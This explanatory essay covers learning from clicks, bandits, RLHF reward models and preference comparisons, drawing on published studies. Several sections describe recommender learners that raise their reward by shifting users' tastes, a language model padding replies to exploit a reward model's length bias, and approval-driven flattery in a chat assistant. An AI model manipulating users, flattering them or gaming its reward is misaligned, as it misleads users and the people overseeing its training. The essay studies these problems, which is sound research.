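A perfect log of clicks does not show whether the reader benefited from what she clicked on. She may click on a headline and find the article disappointing, or enjoy light stories for a month and then lose interest in the site. The site may also gradually change her tastes, so that her later clicks reflect preferences it helped to form. Engineers can detect disappointment within minutes and loss of interest within months, but a change in taste is harder to detect because it appears in the log only as more clicks.

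### Clicks and satisfaction

Kim, Awadallah and colleagues (2014) note in *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* that clicks are the most widely used behavioral sign that a search succeeded, but that people also click because of where a result appears and how its caption reads. Suppose 60 percent of visitors look at the top item in a list and 15 percent look at the fourth. If one in ten people who notice an article click on it, its click rate at the top will be 6 percent. An article that gets clicks from two in ten people who notice it will have a click rate of only 3 percent in fourth place. Randomization solves this problem. Yahoo and MSN tried out articles in the same prominent slot, so position could not favor any of them.

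Randomization doesn't help with a misleading headline. Showing clickbait to a random sample of visitors gives an unbiased estimate of how many people fall for it, and more data only makes that estimate more precise. Exploration and IPS correct for the system's own past choices, not for a poor choice of reward. (Clickbait can also draw its clicks faster than other articles, which is one reason the Decision Service holds every record for the same 10 minutes.)

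The usual remedy is to count a click only if the person stays on the page, typically for 30 seconds or more. Suppose two articles are each shown 1,000 times. The first gets 60 clicks, but only 18 of those readers stay that long. The second gets 40 clicks, and 28 readers stay. Changing the reward from all clicks to these long clicks will make a bandit favor the second article instead of the first, with no other change to the algorithm.

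A single dwell-time threshold is crude, though. Kim and colleagues describe one person who searched about abdominal aortic aneurysms, spent 55 seconds on a difficult page, and was dissatisfied. Another needed only 19 seconds to find out what to serve with chicken parmesan. The researchers therefore modeled the dwell times of satisfied and dissatisfied searchers separately for different topics and levels of difficulty.

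Yi and colleagues at Yahoo took up the same idea in 2014. They used the time a reader spent on an article to personalize Yahoo's own content, after adjusting for differences such as the reader's device. Barbieri, Silvestri and Lalmas, also at Yahoo, applied the idea to advertising in *Improving Post-Click User Engagement on Native Ads via Survival Analysis*. They predicted how long a visitor would stay on an advertiser's page, using survival analysis, a statistical method for predicting the time until an event. They built these predictions into the ranking of ads, to promote the ones that people would both click on and read.

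The absence of a click is ambiguous too. PPC Land reports on a randomized experiment with 1,065 desktop Chrome users. When Google showed an AI-written overview with the search results, clicks through to other sites fell by 39.8 percent, but users did not rate their searches measurably higher. A bandit rewarded for clicks would count each lost click as a failure. If each one meant that the overview had answered the question on the spot, the ratings should have risen.

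### What Twitter users said they wanted

Asking people is a more direct way to test a proxy. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. At the time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 users and collected, for each, the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see more like them.

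Overall, readers slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the most recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's political tweets expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations), made readers angrier (0.37), and made them feel worse about their political opponents. Yet Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it.

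So engagement gave some indication of what people wanted, but it failed on an important subject. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study captured only one moment. Earlier studies of angry content often did not account for whom people had chosen to follow, but Milli and colleagues did, using recent tweets from followed accounts as their baseline.

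They also used the survey answers to simulate a ranking, picking the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see from the 20 or so in the study. This ranking contained less anger and less partisanship, mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. The simulation may exaggerate the problem, because such a small pool may have included few civil tweets from opponents. Still, people's stated preferences are biased too, and a system that follows them will reproduce those biases.

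### The bug that raised Bing's revenue

A user who is satisfied today may still leave next month. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an unusually clear example from Bing, where a bug gave one group in a live test very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 percent, and revenue per user by more than 30 percent.

When a bug made Bing return useless results, people had to search again, and they clicked on more ads because the ads were now relatively more relevant. The bug looked like a success by the measures Bing's executives cared about most, share of all searches and revenue per search. Kohavi and colleagues compare it to raising prices in a shop, which brings in more money until the customers go elsewhere.

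To find a better measure, they broke the monthly number of queries into three factors:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users can't measure success in a test, because the experimenters decide how many people go into each group. Queries per session should fall if people find what they want faster, but they also fall when people give up. That leaves sessions per user, which rises if satisfied people come back. Bing made it a key part of how it judged experiments.

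Suppose someone has ten sessions a month with two queries in each, or 20 queries in total. Worse results might raise this to 2.2 queries per session, or 22 in total, the same 10 percent increase that the bug produced. If the person then has only nine sessions a month, the total falls to 19.8, slightly below the original 20.

However, sessions per user would make a poor reward for a bandit, because next week's visit depends on dozens of earlier choices and on much else in the reader's life, whereas a click arrives within seconds and can be traced to one article. Such measures are also hard to estimate precisely. Kohavi and colleagues found that running a test for longer did not narrow the margin of error for several of Bing's key metrics. A practical compromise is to let the algorithm learn from clicks and use return visits to decide whether to keep it.

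### How people learn to ignore ads

Google studied a slower version of the same problem. Showing more ads brings more clicks at first, but people who see too many poor ones stop looking at them. If an extra ad raises clicks by 10 percent and users then become 12.5 percent less likely to click on any ad, the site ends up with about 4 percent fewer clicks than before.

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* why an ordinary test, even a long one, can't accurately measure how extra ads gradually change people's behavior. The immediate effect of the ads is much larger and varies with the season and with other updates to the system. The researchers found it basically impossible to correct for this variation with a statistical model, so they changed the design of the experiment.

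1. They divided users at random into two groups, identified by browser cookies, and showed one group the new mix of ads for about three months.
2. Afterward they showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often people clicked had to come from what they had seen earlier.
3. To follow the change as it happened, they also drew a fresh random sample of users each day and gave it the new mix for that day only. These people saw the same ads as the long-term group, but nearly all their previous experience was with the old mix.

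For ten changes to the ads, the difference between the long-term group and the daily samples followed a curve of roughly this form:

$$d(t) = d_{\infty}\,\big(1 - e^{-\lambda t}\big)$$

Here $d(t)$ is the change in people's tendency to click after time $t$, and $d_{\infty}$ is the level at which it settles. The speed of learning, $\lambda$, was about the same for all ten changes. Analysts who know $\lambda$ can estimate $d_{\infty}$ before people have finished adjusting. The final effect depended on ad quality, and better ads made people more willing to click than before.

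Google acted on these results in 2011 by changing its ad-ranking formula to include the long-term effect of showing each ad, giving more weight to whether users were satisfied after clicking. Over two years it also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. They give no revenue figures, but a company that depends on advertising is unlikely to have made that cut without strong evidence.

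The change to the ranking formula is a useful model for bandits. The system still makes one choice at a time, but the reward includes a prediction of that choice's delayed effects. Obtaining these predictions is slow, because each three-month study supplies a single data point.

### MSN's engagement check

During the two-week tests on MSN in which the Decision Service got more clicks than the editors, sessions per user (a measure of return visits) and session length stayed the same or improved. The ads beside the articles, which the system did not control, also got more clicks. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the click rate was aligned with MSN's longer-term goals in this case.

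This is good evidence against the simplest worry, that optimizing a page for clicks drives readers away. Two weeks is long enough for daily readers to tire of a page full of empty headlines. But it is short compared with Google's three months, and Agarwal and colleagues give no session figures or margins of error. MSN's editors also chose every article in the pool, a safeguard Twitter lacked, so the bandit could select the most clickable story only from those they had approved.

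### Rewards that grow when the user changes

Return visits are also a flawed measure, because a site can raise them by shifting people toward tastes that are easier to satisfy. If angry partisans click more reliably than people with mixed interests, a site gets more clicks by turning readers with mixed interests into angry partisans. Sessions per user would also rise, and reader satisfaction in surveys might too.

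Whether an algorithm will learn to do this depends partly on how far ahead it looks. A system that plans ahead values action $a$ in context $x$ as

$$Q(x,a) = r(x,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(x')\big]$$

where $r(x,a)$ is the immediate reward, $x'$ is the situation at the next visit, $V(x')$ is the most that the system can expect to gain from then on, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of the future. Changing the reader's tastes pays off through the second term. A contextual bandit sets $\gamma$ to zero, so it will not give up a click today to create a more profitable reader tomorrow.

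Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) reduced this to a small game in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. On each turn the learner either takes a reward ("defect") or invests in the next turn ("cooperate"). Investing stands for changing the users. The reward depends on the current move and the previous one.

| Current move | Reward if the last move was "take" | Reward if the last move was "invest" |
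|---|---|---|
| Take | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Invest | −1 | 0 |

Investing lowers the learner's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 on the next turn, so a system that plans ahead will invest whenever the discount factor $\gamma$ is above 0.5. A true one-step learner will always take, even though this earns it −0.5 per turn instead of 0. The test's designers want this result because they do not want the learner to increase its reward by changing its users. Simple one-step learners almost always passed.

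They often failed once the researchers added a second layer of learning, which trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. No individual learner looked ahead, but those that had happened to invest had higher rewards when they were compared, so they were copied. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent comparisons.

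Krueger and colleagues then built a simulated news site where seeing a story increased readers' interest in its topic. The same kind of selection made the recommender more accurate and also changed readers' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were already right more than 60 percent of the time. The simulation assumes that tastes shift, so it shows how selection can exploit such shifts, but not how large they are in real life.

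### Does one-step learning protect users after repeated retraining?

In one test that bears directly on bandits, Krueger and colleagues ran a one-step learner with epsilon-greedy exploration and no second layer. In three of five runs, it kept investing 80 to 90 percent of the time. The learner averaged the rewards it had received for each move. Because it had mostly invested after investing and taken after taking, these averages made investing look better than it was and taking look worse.

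IPS, a bandit method, corrects this failure by giving more weight to rare takes during a long run of investing, so the estimates for both moves cover the same mixture of previous turns. Taking then correctly comes out 0.5 ahead. Recording the previous move as part of the context would also work. A site that logs its propensities correctly, as MSN did, is therefore safer than one that retrains an ordinary click predictor.

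Correct propensities do not stop a policy from following changes that it causes by accident. Imagine that readers click on 5 percent of local stories and 4 percent of angry political ones, but that anyone who sees an angry story clicks on 10 percent of them from then on. A system that plans ahead will show the angry story immediately, losing 0.01 clicks today to gain 0.05 on each later visit. A one-step bandit prefers the local story but sometimes explores. At MSN's settings, with a pool of 20 articles, a particular article that the policy does not favor still has a 1.65 percent chance of the top slot on each visit. Over 100 visits, 81 percent of readers would see an angry story in that position at least once. The bandit's features include each reader's past clicks, so after retraining it would learn to give these readers more of the same. It would reach nearly the same result as the planner,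 only more slowly, although nothing in its training rewarded it for changing anyone. (Real tastes presumably change less abruptly.)

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of system on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. In their model, which comes from economics, users gradually adopt tastes that suit what the system shows them. The researchers measured engagement by how well the items users chose matched their tastes at that moment. They also scored the same items by the tastes users started with, and by the tastes users would have developed under random recommendations.

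| System | Engagement | Scored by starting tastes | Scored by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Planning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planning system got 31 percent more engagement than the one-step system, but its items had no value when judged by users' original tastes. The one-step system shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but less. Its items were worth only about a third of their engagement score when judged by those original tastes. The lower two rows show systems trained to do well on all three measures at once. With this change, the planning system lost some engagement but gave people items they would have liked from the start. So planning ahead need not be harmful if the objective penalizes changing users' tastes.

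Carroll and colleagues chose a setting that rewards manipulation and acknowledge that no one has measured how much of it occurs in practice. The evidence from real users is mixed. Milli and colleagues found that single tweets changed how people felt about their opponents, at least momentarily. They also cite a 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram by Guess and colleagues, which found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on hostility between political camps after up to three months. That experiment did not measure changes in what people like to read and could not capture how algorithms affect what people post.

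Engineers can also act as the second layer of selection. Each time a company compares two policies on fixed groups of users for several weeks and keeps the one with more return visits, it credits the winner for any change the policy caused in its users. Long tests are the best protection against Bing's mistake, but they also increase the danger of selecting policies for how they change users. This selection is much weaker than in Krueger and colleagues' algorithm because a company compares far fewer policies, but it may continue for years.

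Krueger and colleagues tried a countermeasure that resembles Google's daily samples. They moved the learners between copies of the environment on every turn, so that no learner benefited from the changes it had made. This largely solved the problem in the small game but did not work well on the simulated news site.

### Users who click and raters who judge

RLHF as used for InstructGPT avoids several of these problems because its reward comes from people who read whole replies and compare them. A headline that oversells its article can fool someone deciding whether to click, but a rater would see the article too. In Milli and colleagues' terms, RLHF learns from stated preferences. Social media companies seldom have these because few users answer surveys, but OpenAI paid people to provide them.

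Instructions also let a company ask raters about qualities that clicks don't measure. A user who believes a false answer may be as pleased with it as with a true one. OpenAI wanted its model to be helpful, honest and harmless, and it could ask its raters to consider all three. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarizing a given text (21 percent of the time versus 41 percent). It also produced about a quarter less toxic text when asked to be respectful, though it did no better on two tests of social bias. These gains came from the whole procedure, including the written demonstrations, so they can't be attributed to the raters' instructions alone.

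A company can also ask raters for their reasons, have them judge accuracy and tone separately, and investigate when two of them disagree. A click is recorded as the same single bit whether it came from curiosity, interest, habit or error, and no one can ask the reader afterward which it was.

Raters, unlike the customers who write the prompts, have no stake in the answer. In OpenAI's comparison data, 45.6 percent of customer prompts asked the model to generate text, such as a short story. The customer who wanted the story knows whether it is for a child or a writing class, and a programmer who asks for code can run it inside the program it was meant for. A rater has to guess these things and is paid whether or not the guess is right. Ouyang and colleagues say that their method aligns the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and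 not with human values in general.

Raters miss delayed effects too. They judge a reply when it is written, so they can't see whether the advice worked or whether a student who got the answer learned anything. Google could follow the same people for three months, but a paid comparison of two replies involves no later visits to track.

InstructGPT's training, however, nearly removed the incentive to change people's tastes. During reinforcement learning, the prompts came from a fixed collection and the reward model did not change, so a reply could not affect later prompts or how later replies were scored. Krueger and colleagues had warned in 2020 that training on human feedback can have the same problem as news recommenders, because a system may raise its score by changing the preferences of the people who judge it. Their paper discusses contextual bandits for news and cites Li and colleagues'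 work at Yahoo. Jan Leike, who co-wrote it, later co-led the team that built InstructGPT. The warning applies only if the same people keep judging the system after it has had time to influence them. OpenAI's contractors mostly judged early versions of the model, but people who use a chat assistant every day meet that condition. Their approval contributed to the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025.

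## From clicks to comparisons and reward models

InstructGPT's reward model learned from choices among several replies to the same prompt, while the bandit on Yahoo's front page learned from clicks on one featured article at a time. Search engines fall between the two. Their users usually see ten results at once, and since 2002 researchers have treated clicks on those results as choices among them.

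### Reading a preference into a click

Joachims (2002), in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, gives the example of someone who searched for "support vector machine" and clicked on the first, third and seventh of ten results. These clicks don't reliably show which of the ten pages were relevant, because the person may never have looked at the last three and may have clicked on the third only because nothing better was in sight.

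Joachims infers only that some results are probably more relevant than others. If people read from the top down, this person saw the second result and skipped it before clicking on the third, so the third is probably more relevant than the second. By the same reasoning, the seventh is probably more relevant than the second, fourth, fifth and sixth. The three clicks yield five comparisons. The click on the first result yields none because there was nothing above it to skip.

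Each of these comparisons favors a lower result over a higher one, so a program could satisfy them all by reversing the list. For each clicked page, Joachims added 50 artificial comparisons that ranked it above a random page from the candidates. These kept the learned ranking fairly close to the original rankings, much as the KL penalty keeps a language model close to its starting point.

About 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund then used a search engine that combined results from Google and four rivals. Joachims trained a ranking function on 260 of their queries and compared the learned ranking with Google's. The users clicked on more of the learned ranking's top results for 29 queries and on more of Google's for 13. The learned ranking also beat a simple merger of the five engines' results, by 21 queries to 9, so the gain did not come just from having more engines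 to draw on.

The method assumes that people see the results they skip. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) checked this by tracking the eyes of 29 Cornell students as they used Google to answer ten questions. Before clicking on the third result, students had looked at the second 83 percent of the time and at the first 74 percent of the time. They had looked at the result just below their click only about half the time.

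Five judges also ranked the results by how promising their titles and snippets looked. The judges agreed with the preferences inferred from clicks 80.8 percent of the time, and with each other 89.5 percent of the time. Clicks, which were free to collect, therefore matched a judge's preferences nearly as well as another judge did.

A second group of students showed why single clicks are hard to interpret. Some of them unknowingly saw Google's top two results switched or the whole list reversed. Students who clicked on just one of the top two results chose the first 34 times out of 36 when the judges preferred it, but chose the second only 9 times out of 24 when the judges preferred that one. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007) suggest in the longer version of the study, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, that people trusted the search engine's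 order. Students who saw reversed lists also clicked on results that the judges considered worse, because there were fewer good results near the top.

Inferring preferences only over skipped results handles both problems. This rule records a preference only when someone clicks a result ranked below one they skipped, and only between results on the same page. Its accuracy didn't change significantly when the researchers altered the order. Another rule, which prefers a clicked result to the unclicked one just below it, looked slightly better on Google's normal lists, with 84.1 percent agreement. But Google's order was already mostly right, so someone who blindly clicked the first result every time would have scored 62.4 percent by that rule.

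These preferences are still about the snippet, which is all the person has seen before clicking. When judges ranked the pages rather than the snippets, they agreed with the clicks 78.2 percent of the time and with each other 86.4 percent of the time. Comparing results corrects for position and weak competition, but not for misleading snippets.

### Two rankings in one list

A search engine can also use clicks to compare two whole rankings by mixing their results in one list, a method called interleaving. Radlinski and Craswell (2010), in *Comparing the Sensitivity of Information Retrieval Metrics*, use a version that works like two captains picking teams. A coin toss decides which ranking goes first. That ranking adds its top result to the list, the other adds its highest result not already there, and another coin toss starts the next round.

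Suppose ranking A lists pages p, q, r and s, and ranking B lists q, t, p and u. A wins the first toss and picks p, and B picks q. B wins the second toss and picks t, and A picks r because q is taken. The user sees p, q, t, r, with no sign of which ranking supplied each page. If she clicks on q and t, B wins this search by two clicks to none. Position favors neither ranking, since each is equally likely to pick first.

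An ordinary A/B test shows each person only one ranking, so differences between people obscure the difference between rankings. Suppose people make 5 clicks on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and ranking A's results are 2 percent more likely to attract a click than ranking B's. The difference would be 0.1 clicks per person, and an A/B test would need about 40,000 people for that to be twice the standard error. With interleaving, someone who clicks a lot does so on both rankings, so most of that variation cancels out and about 8,000 people would be enough.

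The gain can be larger in practice, and *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* reports that interleaving was 60 times as sensitive as A/B tests in ten experiments on Amazon's product search. Radlinski and Craswell compared interleaving with paid judgments, and found that detecting a very small improvement in a commercial search engine took about 5,000 queries with judged results, or about 50,000 interleaved searches by ordinary users. The judgments are slow and expensive to collect, and the judges, like RLHF's raters, have trouble knowing what the original user wanted.

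This technique doesn't carry over directly to chat assistants, because half of one reply mixed with half of another would make no sense. Someone has to read both replies in full. Radlinski and Craswell point out that showing users two search rankings side by side requires a different interface, so researchers no longer observe them in a natural setting. The same applies when a chat assistant stops to ask users which of two replies is better.

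### Dueling bandits

Interleaving shows which of two rankings did better but gives neither a score. In 2009 Yue and colleagues formalized learning from such results as the dueling bandit problem. On each round the learner picks two actions, $a$ and $b$, and observes only which one wins. Let $P(a,b)$ be the average result, counting a win for $a$ as 1 and a loss as −1. If $a$ wins 65 percent of the time, $P(a,b)$ is 0.3.

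When one action $a^*$ beats all the others, the learner's regret over $T$ rounds is

$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[ P(a^*, a_t) + P(a^*, b_t) \big]$$

Both actions count toward regret, because a real user experiences both. The learner has no regret only when it picks $a^*$ twice, but comparing $a^*$ with itself provides no information. This probably explains why the dueling-bandit algorithms that Melikidze and colleagues tried performed poorly.

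In the same year, Yue and Joachims published a method for improving a policy using only duels. The learner compares the current policy with a slightly altered copy and moves a little toward the copy if it wins. Like most methods that take small steps, it is guaranteed to work only if there are no inferior local optima where it could get stuck.

*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) added context to dueling bandits. The learner sees information about the user or the query, picks two actions and observes which one wins. Its goal is a policy that beats other policies on average over all contexts. If the context is a prompt and the actions are two replies, this is a fair description of how developers collect human comparisons for RLHF. The paper also analyzes a version in which the learner explores for a fixed number of rounds and then delivers a finished policy,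 much as OpenAI collected its comparisons first and trained InstructGPT afterward.

### When no option is best

An ordinary bandit always has a best action, the one with the highest expected reward, but a bandit that learns from comparisons may not have one. For example, a site might have three articles and three groups of readers with these preferences.

| Share of readers | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
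|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | B | C |
| 35% | B | C | A |
| 25% | C | A | B |

If 65 percent of readers prefer article A to B, 75 percent prefer B to C, and 60 percent prefer C to A, the majority preferences form a cycle, even though each reader ranks the three articles consistently. Whichever article the site picks, most readers would prefer another one. Dudík and colleagues cite evidence that dueling-bandit problems without an overall winner arise regularly in practice, although most earlier algorithms relied on the assumption that one exists.

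Their solution is to let the site choose at random. A von Neumann winner is a set of probabilities $w(a)$ for which

$$\sum_a w(a)\, P(a,b) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } b$$

In the example, the site should show A 50 percent of the time, B 20 percent and C 30 percent. This mixture wins against B with probability $0.5 \times 0.65 + 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.25 = 0.5$, and the result against A or C is the same, so no article beats the mixture more than half the time.

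A von Neumann winner always exists. Suppose two players each pick an article, and the one whose article a random reader prefers wins. The rules are the same for both players, so neither can have an advantage, and John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that some random strategy at least breaks even against every opponent. One way to find such a strategy is to run two copies of a bandit algorithm against each other, rewarding each for its wins. This takes too much time and memory if there are many policies, so Dudík and colleagues also designed two algorithms that can search a huge set of policies using an ordinary classifier.

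The mixture isn't especially good for any one reader. If the site could recognize the three groups, it could give each reader their first choice, and the cycle would disappear. So a cycle may mean that the context lacks relevant information about the reader.

### The Bradley-Terry model

RLHF usually avoids these complications by assuming that every reply has a score. In the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, the probability that a rater prefers reply $y_1$ to reply $y_2$ for prompt $x$ is

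$$\Pr(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 means a 50 percent chance, a gap of 1 means 73 percent, and a gap of 2 means 88 percent. To train the reward model, developers minimize

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

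averaged over all comparisons, where $y_w$ is the reply that the rater preferred and $y_l$ the other one. If the model scored $y_w$ higher by 1, the loss is 0.31. If it scored $y_w$ lower by 1, the loss is 1.31, and the comparison pushes the two scores apart almost three times as hard.

Joachims had trained his search engine in nearly the same way. His program scored each page with a weighted sum of features, such as how well its title matched the query, and looked for weights that put the preferred page of each pair ahead by at least 1. The loss for a pair was the shortfall, so a gap of 1 gave a loss of 0 and a gap of −1 gave a loss of 2. This loss has a sharp corner, unlike the smooth Bradley-Terry loss, and OpenAI used a large neural network instead of a weighted sum. But both methods use people's choices between pairs to train a scoring function that can rank items nobody has compared.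 Joachims also noted that scores need to be consistent only within a query. The same holds for a reward model trained only on comparisons, since adding 1 to the score of every reply to a prompt changes none of the predictions.

A model that gives each reply a single score cannot represent cyclic preferences. If raters prefer A to B 73 percent of the time and B to C 73 percent of the time, the model predicts that they prefer A to C 88 percent of the time. If raters had the preferences of the three groups of readers, and compared every pair of articles equally often, the best-fitting scores would be 0.07 for A, 0.13 for B and −0.20 for C. A policy that maximizes this reward would always choose B. The model would predict that raters prefer B to A 52 percent of the time when the true figure is 35 percent, and more data would not correct this error.

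B comes first because it does so well against C, so the result depends on which alternatives happen to be in the data. If someone adds an exact copy of B, A beats B twice and moves into first place. Dudík and colleagues make the same objection to a rule that picks the action with the best average record against the others. The von Neumann winner doesn't have this problem, because the copies of B would share its 20 percent. The weakness matters for language models because they often write many nearly identical replies.

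Raters can disagree without their preferences forming a cycle. If 60 percent of raters prefer a blunt answer and 40 percent a gentle one, the score gap will be 0.4, and a policy that only maximizes reward will always give the blunt answer. The von Neumann winner would do the same, because an answer that wins 60 percent of the time beats any mixture of the two. The gap also doesn't show how strongly raters feel. The same 60 percent could come from raters who are nearly all indifferent or from two camps that strongly dislike each other's favorite. Telling the model who is asking would help more than changing how the votes are counted.

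### Von Neumann winners in language model training

Some researchers train language models directly on preferences instead of using a single score. They treat training as a game in which two policies answer the same prompt and the preferred reply wins. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. If both players use the same policy at equilibrium, that policy is a von Neumann winner, meaning it wins at least half the time against any other policy. This may not hold exactly if training penalizes moving away from a reference model.

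Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, study one such game and cite the 2015 paper by Dudík and colleagues on why a single best option may not exist. They represent each reply by a list of numbers $\phi$ and model the probability that the first reply wins as

$$\Pr(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \mu\big(\phi_1^\top \Theta\, \phi_2\big)$$

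where $\mu$ turns any number into a probability and $\Theta$ is a matrix built so that swapping the replies reverses the sign. With one number for each of the articles A, B and C, $\Theta$ would simply be a table of who beats whom and by how much, and it could store the cycle exactly.

Their results are theoretical. They prove that the learned policy's distance from equilibrium shrinks with the square of the error in $\Theta$, for a wide class of penalties that includes the KL penalty. For evidence from real language models, they point to experiments published in 2024, which they call promising. They also describe Bradley-Terry reward models as the common approach, so in 2026 the game-based methods had not replaced the standard one. One practical disadvantage of the game-based methods is that 16 replies form 120 pairs to compare, while a reward model needs only 16 scores.

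### Were click predictors already reward models?

Web companies were, in a sense, using reward models years before RLHF. Yahoo's click models scored an article for a visitor, and Bing's click predictor scored an advertisement for a search, much as a reward model scores a reply to a prompt. These models could also score a new item before anyone had seen it.

Click predictors estimate a probability, however, and its absolute level matters. In the earlier Bing example, adding one percentage point to both ads' click probabilities would cut the winner's price from $1.50 to $1.00. The scores of a Bradley-Terry reward model have no such fixed level. Like a click on a reversed list of search results, a high score shows that a reply is better than the alternatives, which may all be bad. (Meta has since trained a reward model to predict whether users will react to a reply with a heart, which is closer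 to a click predictor.)

Yahoo's model only had to rank the articles in the editors' small pool, whereas a reward model has to score text that no one has judged, while another model is trained to find whatever scores highest. Even purely random errors do more damage in the second case. Suppose all the replies are equally good and the reward model's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest-scoring of 20 replies will be overrated by about 0.9 on average, and the highest-scoring of a million by about 2.4. The reward model would give these replies a 72 percent and a 92 percent chance, respectively, of beating a reply with an accurate score, when the real chance is 50 percent.

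Real errors are also systematic, so a language model can learn to reproduce them. Suppose raters prefer the longer of two replies 60 percent of the time because it is usually more complete, and the reward model therefore adds 0.4 to a reply's score for each doubling in length. A language model could then pad a 100-word reply to 800 words and gain 1.2, which would give the padded version a predicted 77 percent chance of being preferred to the original. A news site's algorithm can't do anything similar, because it can't rewrite the articles.

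Mistakes also have different consequences. If Yahoo's model overrated an article, the site showed it, few people clicked, and the estimate came down within minutes. The lasting errors were underestimates, like that of the sports article in Hsu's example. In training against a fixed reward model, overestimates persist instead. The language model moves toward the replies that the reward model overrates, and no rater sees them in time to lower their scores.

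## Improving a policy without trusting the data too far

A bandit that learns from an old log can go wrong in the same way as a language model trained against a fixed reward model. Both search for actions with the highest estimated value, and so favor actions whose value is overestimated. Suppose a site has shown 20 articles at random and 5 percent of visitors have clicked. A very flexible policy could memorize the log and choose the article that each recorded visitor saw. IPS would count every click 20 times and estimate the policy's click rate at 100 percent, although the policy would do no better than random choice with new visitors.

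IPS is unbiased for a single policy chosen in advance. When a policy is picked from many because it has the highest IPS estimate, that estimate tends to be too high, because the search is likely to pick a policy that happened to do well in the logged data.

### Policy learning as weighted classification

The Decision Service trained its policy as a classifier with payoffs from IPS. In general, such a learner looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

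$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{r_i}{p_i}\, \mathbf{1}\{\pi(x_i) = a_i\}$$

This is the score of a classifier that guesses the logged action $a_i$ from the context $x_i$ and earns $r_i/p_i$ points for each correct guess. Suppose one teenager clicked on a sports article that the site showed with probability 0.1, and a similar teenager clicked on a politics article that it showed with probability 0.9. The first record is worth 10 points and the second 1.1, so a classifier that has to make the same guess for both teenagers will choose sports. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, by Swaminathan and Joachims, notes that reducing the problem to classification works when there are few possible actions.

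The scale of the reward matters more than in ordinary classification. If an engineer records a loss of 1 for each non-click and 0 for each click, then looks for the policy with the lowest estimated loss, a policy that never takes a logged action scores best, because its estimated loss is zero. Swaminathan and Joachims fix this by shifting the scale so that the worst possible outcome counts as 0 and anything better counts in the policy's favor, which means a policy gets no credit for actions that are not in the log.

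The memorizing policy benefits from the opposite weakness, because it matches the log far more often than a policy that hadn't memorized it could. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, propose self-normalization (dividing by the sum of the weights) for learning a policy. That would bring the memorizing policy's estimate down to 5 percent. But a policy that chose the logged article only on visits that led to a click would still get an estimate of 100 percent.

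### Counterfactual risk minimization

Swaminathan and Joachims's main proposal is to rank policies by a cautious estimate. In terms of rewards, their learner maximizes

$$\hat V_M(\pi) - \lambda \sqrt{\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\pi)}{n}}$$

where $\hat V_M$ is the IPS estimate with every weight capped at $M$, and the square root is its standard error. The number $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution.

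In the earlier example of 1,000 logged visits, articles A and B had estimates of 0.050 and 0.080, with standard errors of 0.007 and 0.028. If we ignore the cap, a learner with $\lambda = 1$ scores them at 0.043 and 0.052 and chooses B. With $\lambda = 2$, the scores are 0.035 and 0.024, and it chooses A. An upper confidence bound would add the margin instead of subtracting it, because a site that is still exploring will soon collect data showing whether B is poor. A learner with only a finished log cannot correct its choice this way before deployment.

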